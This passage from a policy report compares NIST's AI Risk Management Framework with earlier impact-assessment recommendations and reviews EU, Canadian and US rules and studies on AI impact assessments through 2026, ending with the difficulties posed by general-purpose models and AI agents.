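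| Affected people help design assessments | Consultation and feedback | Weaker |
| Bans on unacceptable systems | Advice to stop when risks are unacceptable | Weaker |
| Periodic reassessment | Regular review at intervals the organization chooses | Close, but less specific |
| Link to purchasing | Management of risks from suppliers; no purchasing condition | Missing |

The measures missing from the first row would have let outsiders check on the organization. Version 1.0 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A company can therefore meet this outcome entirely with its own staff. The framework also calls for organizations to report incidents and errors to affected communities and to let people appeal a system's results. But a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked the applications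 has no reason to appeal. Notice had the least support of any measure in the five frameworks Au Yeung compared, and it had no more support in NIST's framework.

Under the framework, organizations consult affected communities about a particular system, and an organization's own risk tolerance helps determine how much consultation is necessary. Au Yeung wanted those communities to help write the criteria. NIST did open its drafts to public comment, so anybody could try to influence the general outcomes, but a trade association can read and reply to several drafts much more easily than a group of benefit claimants can.

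The framework is voluntary, but its advice on unacceptable risks is strong. Under the second draft, an organization whose system is already doing serious harm or threatens a catastrophe should safely stop developing and using the system until it has reduced the risks enough. UC Berkeley quoted this advice with approval, and version 1.0 kept it almost unchanged. Neither document prescribes how much risk is tolerable. In April 2022, Barrett and colleagues had asked for example thresholds, perhaps taken from the EU's draft law, to give organizations a shared idea of what "unacceptable" means. Version 1.0 has none, so two companies can follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

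The framework follows the recommendation on reassessment more closely. It calls for monitoring after launch and for periodic review at intervals the organization sets. It doesn't define which changes in a learning system are notable enough to require a new assessment, but the recommendation didn't define them in any detail either.

The missing link to purchasing matters most for whether anyone follows the rest. Version 1.0 helps a buyer think about the risks of a vendor's software or data, but it does not suggest that the buyer refuse products without an assessment. NIST does not control what other agencies buy, so it could only have recommended such a condition. In their guidance on high-consequence risks, Barrett and colleagues write that insurers and courts may come to expect companies to use the framework as evidence of reasonable care, and that regulators may later make parts of it compulsory.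 This incentive is plausible because organizations already use NIST's cybersecurity framework to demonstrate care. But it works slowly and is weakest for harms that rarely lead to a lawsuit or an insurance claim, whereas a purchasing rule would apply before the system reached anyone.

NIST largely did not meet Au Yeung's more general request for stricter elements than the Privacy Framework had. The AI RMF covers more kinds of harm, but every part of it is optional. It even lacks the Privacy Framework's "Implementation Tiers," which describe how thorough an organization's risk management is. NIST left the tiers out of the first draft and asked whether to add them. Barrett and colleagues replied that many users would get little value from them and might confuse them with the EU's risk tiers.

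### Other sources for the same ideas

The framework's resemblance to some of the white paper's recommendations does not show that the white paper influenced it, because NIST had several other sources for each idea, including some of its own publications. The clearest example is reassessment. NIST's 2012 guide to security risk assessments told organizations to decide how long an assessment's results remain valid, and a 2020 catalog of security controls described risk assessment as an ongoing activity throughout a system's life. A 2022 NIST publication on bias in AI extended the idea to algorithmic impact assessments and warned against conducting them only once. Barrett and colleagues quote all three documents in an appendix, and these could largely explain the framework's periodic reviews without the white paper.

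The evidence that the white paper had some influence on NIST is stronger for sustainability. The Berkeley researchers asked NIST to consider sustainability in 2021, citing Au Yeung, and in an April 2022 letter they asked for a separate category of harm to society or the environment. NIST's next draft added harm to the environment and ecosystems to its examples, and UC Berkeley welcomed the change. This is consistent with a small, indirect contribution from the white paper. But NIST could have drawn on the OECD principle and the EU's guidelines without it, and according to the April letter, NIST had already noted the EU principle of "environmental and societal well-being" in its October 2021 draft taxonomy of AI risks.

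NIST also received comments from many others. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee, which speaks for a large society of computing professionals, sent comments in August 2021 and again on the concept paper. *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (Aguirre, Brown and colleagues, 2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, welcomed NIST's attention to catastrophic scenarios. Researchers at the University of Cambridge commented on the same document in CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. By September 2022 the Bipartisan Policy Center was on its third round of comments, and its *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022) lists impact assessments among the areas of expertise behind its advice. These groups did not all want what Au Yeung wanted, but with so many advisers it is very hard to credit a widely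 shared idea to one of them.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argued in successive rounds for a separate "Respond" function to deal with incidents, but version 1.0 has only four functions. The Berkeley group objected when the second draft narrowed planned responses from all identified risks to the most significant ones. The final text still limits planned responses to high-priority risks.

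A citation by NIST itself would be much better evidence of influence. The 2022 guidance on high-consequence risks has such a citation. UC Berkeley thanked NIST for listing it in the draft Playbook as a reference for rating the magnitude of impacts. The guidance contained text written to fit particular parts of the framework, so NIST staff could adopt that text with little work. Au Yeung's recommendations addressed governments in general, and someone would still have had to turn them into outcomes for an organization to meet.

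## What became of the frameworks and recommendations, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the EU had banned certain uses of AI, and Canada required federal departments to reassess their systems on a schedule. Both rules match recommendations in the white paper, although the European Commission had proposed its first bans four months before the paper came out. The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, including a new kind of impact assessment, until December 2027 or later.

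### The EU's bans and delays

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its first bans took effect on February 2, 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists manipulation and social scoring among them, along with three practices that the 2021 proposal had not banned: untargeted scraping of facial images, biometric categorization to infer traits such as religious belief, and some predictive policing of individuals.

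An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two more, covering AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in the law's preamble (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

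Au Yeung had recommended bans and assessments separately, but this ban is hard to apply without an assessment. A company that sells a general image generator has to test both the generator and its safeguards to find out whether the product is legal.

The same law gave the high-risk rules later starting dates but left the general starting date unchanged, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

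| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans |
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on the two kinds of sexual material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

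The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. This is a fair reason for some delay, since companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards. But *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), predicted that providers would rush non-compliant systems to market before the new deadline.

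The law's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. A company could release a hiring program in November 2027, sell it to private employers and avoid those rules as long as it made no significant change. Public authorities cannot rely on this exemption after August 2030. Au Yeung wanted notable changes to lead to a new assessment, but under this law a significant change can bring a system under the high-risk rules for the first time, so a vendor may put off improvements.

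### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The final EU AI Act, unlike the 2021 proposal, requires some organizations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and users of certain systems in finance and insurance. The law firm Taylor Wessing says these finance and insurance systems are those used for credit ratings and for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers will therefore not have to assess their hiring software, even though the Act classifies it as high-risk.

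An organization must complete the assessment before it first uses the system and update it when circumstances change. It must also send the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard template, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The 2026 law lets organizations copy or refer to relevant parts of their existing data protection assessments. This will save work, but those assessments may barely cover other harms, such as a benefits website that some disabled people cannot use.

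The final Act also fills a gap in the 2021 proposal. According to Taylor Wessing, an organization that uses a high-risk system in decisions about people will have to tell them. Like the fundamental rights assessment, this duty will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027.

Outsiders will have less information about AI systems that escape the EU's high-risk rules. A provider can conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a field listed in those rules. Lawmakers considered removing these systems from the public database, but instead kept the duty to register and reduced the information a provider must enter. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this will make the systems harder to track. The reduction is unfortunate because providers classify their own systems, and wrongly classifying one as not high-risk would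 exempt it from all the high-risk requirements.

The AI Act partly fulfilled the German Data Ethics Commission's proposal for an EU regulation with bans. But the commission also proposed requiring published risk assessments for systems at Level 2 and above, including many that the Act does not treat as high-risk.

### Canada's questionnaire and expert reviews

Canada amended its directive in April 2023, after a third review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, notes that the amendments extended the directive to services within government. Departments also have to publish expert reviews before launching a system.

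The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's amended directive requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule, not only when a system's function or scope changes, so a model that keeps retraining itself will eventually be reviewed. The directive sets no interval, but the guide to the questionnaire suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. Departments must test the model for bias as well as its data.

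The questionnaire described in the October 2025 guide has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. Questions about data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points, and the type of decision accounts for only 8.

The scoring gives departments little reason to consult the people affected. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 75 safeguard points. A department needs 60 points to deduct 15% from its risk score, and it can earn 65 from the other safeguards.

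The World Privacy Forum (2024) warned that people can misinterpret scores like these, especially without good guidance. Comparing scores from different years can mislead readers. A raw score of 40 was 32% of the maximum in 2024 (Level II) but 24% in 2025 (Level I). A system's level would not necessarily fall, however, because the new questions might add to its score.

Departments still answer the questionnaire themselves, but the expert review required from Level II now comes with detailed instructions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. They then examine matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy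 and security, with access to the model where possible. The guide gives one to three months as an example timeline for this.

Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and they must disclose conflicts of interest such as earlier work on the system. The guide recommends choosing people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. At Level IV, experts must write at least two independent reports. Outside reviewers are a practical way to supply the expertise that some New Zealand agencies lacked.

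The department still chooses the reviewer, may pay for the work, and can reject recommendations if it gives reasons. A more serious weakness is that Level I systems, such as the Employment Insurance model described earlier, need no review. If a department rates its system too low, it can therefore be exempt from the review that would have caught the mistake.

A fourth review of the directive began after the 2023 amendments. GCcollab's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments formally approve updated assessments and that the directive apply to officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General. The October 2025 guide to the questionnaire includes the approval requirement.

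### Assessments and purchasing in the United States

NIST supplemented the AI RMF in July 2024 with a profile for generative AI, which suggests ways to handle risks such as fabricated answers. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Au Yeung's second recommendation concerned inclusiveness and sustainability, and version 1.0 of the framework had followed it more closely than most of the others.

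In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies stricter instructions than NIST could. Agencies had to complete an impact assessment before using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using systems that fell short unless an official granted a waiver. A companion memorandum covered contracts for such systems. Together the two documents came close to Au Yeung's proposal to tie assessments to purchasing, though only for the federal government's own AI.

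Colorado went further by imposing duties on private companies. Its AI Act, as it stood in December 2024, generally required organizations that use high-risk systems to assess them every year and after certain changes (Berrick, *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, 2024). This fixed interval is stricter than Canada's rule, which lets each department set its own schedule. But the Colorado law allowed one assessment to cover "a comparable set" of systems, and companies had little guidance on which systems were comparable.

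### How companies and governments use assessments

Berrick's report also contains some of the most detailed evidence on assessments inside companies. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, consulted more than 60 companies in 2024. It started with companies' public documents, then held a workshop in July for more than 20 companies, and also conducted many individual interviews. The companies took part anonymously, which probably made them more candid, but many were members of a privacy organization and may have been better prepared than most. The report describes its findings with words such as "many" and "some", so it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

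Many companies assessed a system several times, for example before development, before launch and after a major change. They commonly had trouble getting information from vendors. Some vendors withheld details for commercial reasons, while others sent sales staff or lawyers who could not answer technical questions. The developer of the underlying model might not have given the vendor the information either. One company suggested reminding vendors of their legal obligations and the risk to their reputation, but Berrick doubted that this would always work. Clear terms in the purchase contract would be more reliable, which supports Au Yeung's emphasis on procurement.

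Companies also found it hard to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk enough. In Berrick's example, a chatbot produces far fewer stereotypes in tests before launch, but real users behave differently from the testers and the improvement may not last. Companies also differed in how much risk they would accept. One had no tolerance for cybersecurity risks but was willing to accept some risk in lending to teenagers.

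The interviews suggest that an assessment can easily fail to stop a project. Risk managers who warned that a use of AI was very risky sometimes met resistance, and executives might tell them to work on safeguards instead. Better safeguards may sometimes be the right answer, but if executives never accept "do not proceed" as a result, the assessment can change only how the company carries out the project. Companies also used assessments to protect themselves, for instance against losing trade secrets, which can distract from harm to other people.

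Better forms may help with part of this. In 2024 Edyta Bogucka and colleagues designed a template for assessment reports with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and tried it on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. A second group of 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts found that the resulting report contained the information they needed. This suggests that people can use the template, but the study did not test whether using it led a company to change or abandon a product.

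For Canada, the best recent evidence concerns the government's first public register of AI systems, published in November 2025, not the completed questionnaires. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries, from 42 federal institutions. They counted basic features, such as who used each system and who built it, and then coded the descriptions for information about official procedures, human judgment and the software itself.

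Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The register's entries described technical abilities and efficiency in some detail but included little about the training and judgment staff need to operate the systems, or how staff handle uncertain results. The researchers concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". A person can learn that a system exists but not where an official could have overruled it, which is what someone appealing a decision would most need to know. The study examined only the register's text and did not audit the systems, so the departments may have better procedures than their entries suggest.

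The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in fields such as policing, migration and benefits. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarizes the agency's January report. The interviews predate any fundamental rights assessments required by the AI Act, so they can show what organizations find difficult but not what the assessments achieve.

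Together, these studies show that organizations complete assessments and have trouble with particular steps. There is much less evidence that assessments change decisions. None of the studies compares the harm people suffered with and without an assessment, so they do not measure whether assessments reduce harm.

### General-purpose models and agents

Most of these methods assume that an organization is assessing one system for one known purpose. The Berkeley researchers had raised this limitation with NIST in 2021, and companies in Berrick's study had the same difficulty three years later. A common formula multiplies the severity of a harm by its likelihood, but a company cannot estimate the likelihood of a misuse it has not thought of. Many companies therefore considered unintended uses as well as intended ones.

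EU law now deals with part of this problem. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the requirements for one. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the 2026 law, the chatbot's original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the company access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large provider could put this prohibition in its standard terms, and companies that ignored it would have to assess the product without the original provider's help.

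The 2026 law also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems that have the same provider as their underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and appoint outside auditors. Central supervision should make it easier to find a flaw that affects several of one company's products. It helps less when other organizations build applications on that company's model, because the model and the applications then have different providers.

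AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, create a further problem for rules about human decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an institution using agents under Canada's directive needs a way to apply the directive's Level III and IV rules on human decisions to those agents.

An agent handling a benefits claim might ask the claimant for a document, judge the reply incomplete and close the file before any official has seen it. Officials would still make the final decision on every claim that reached them, but the agent would have determined which claims did. To follow the directive's purpose, the department would have to treat closing a file as a decision and require an official's approval for it. It would also have to review the agent's other possible actions in the same way, and do so again whenever the agent gained a new tool.
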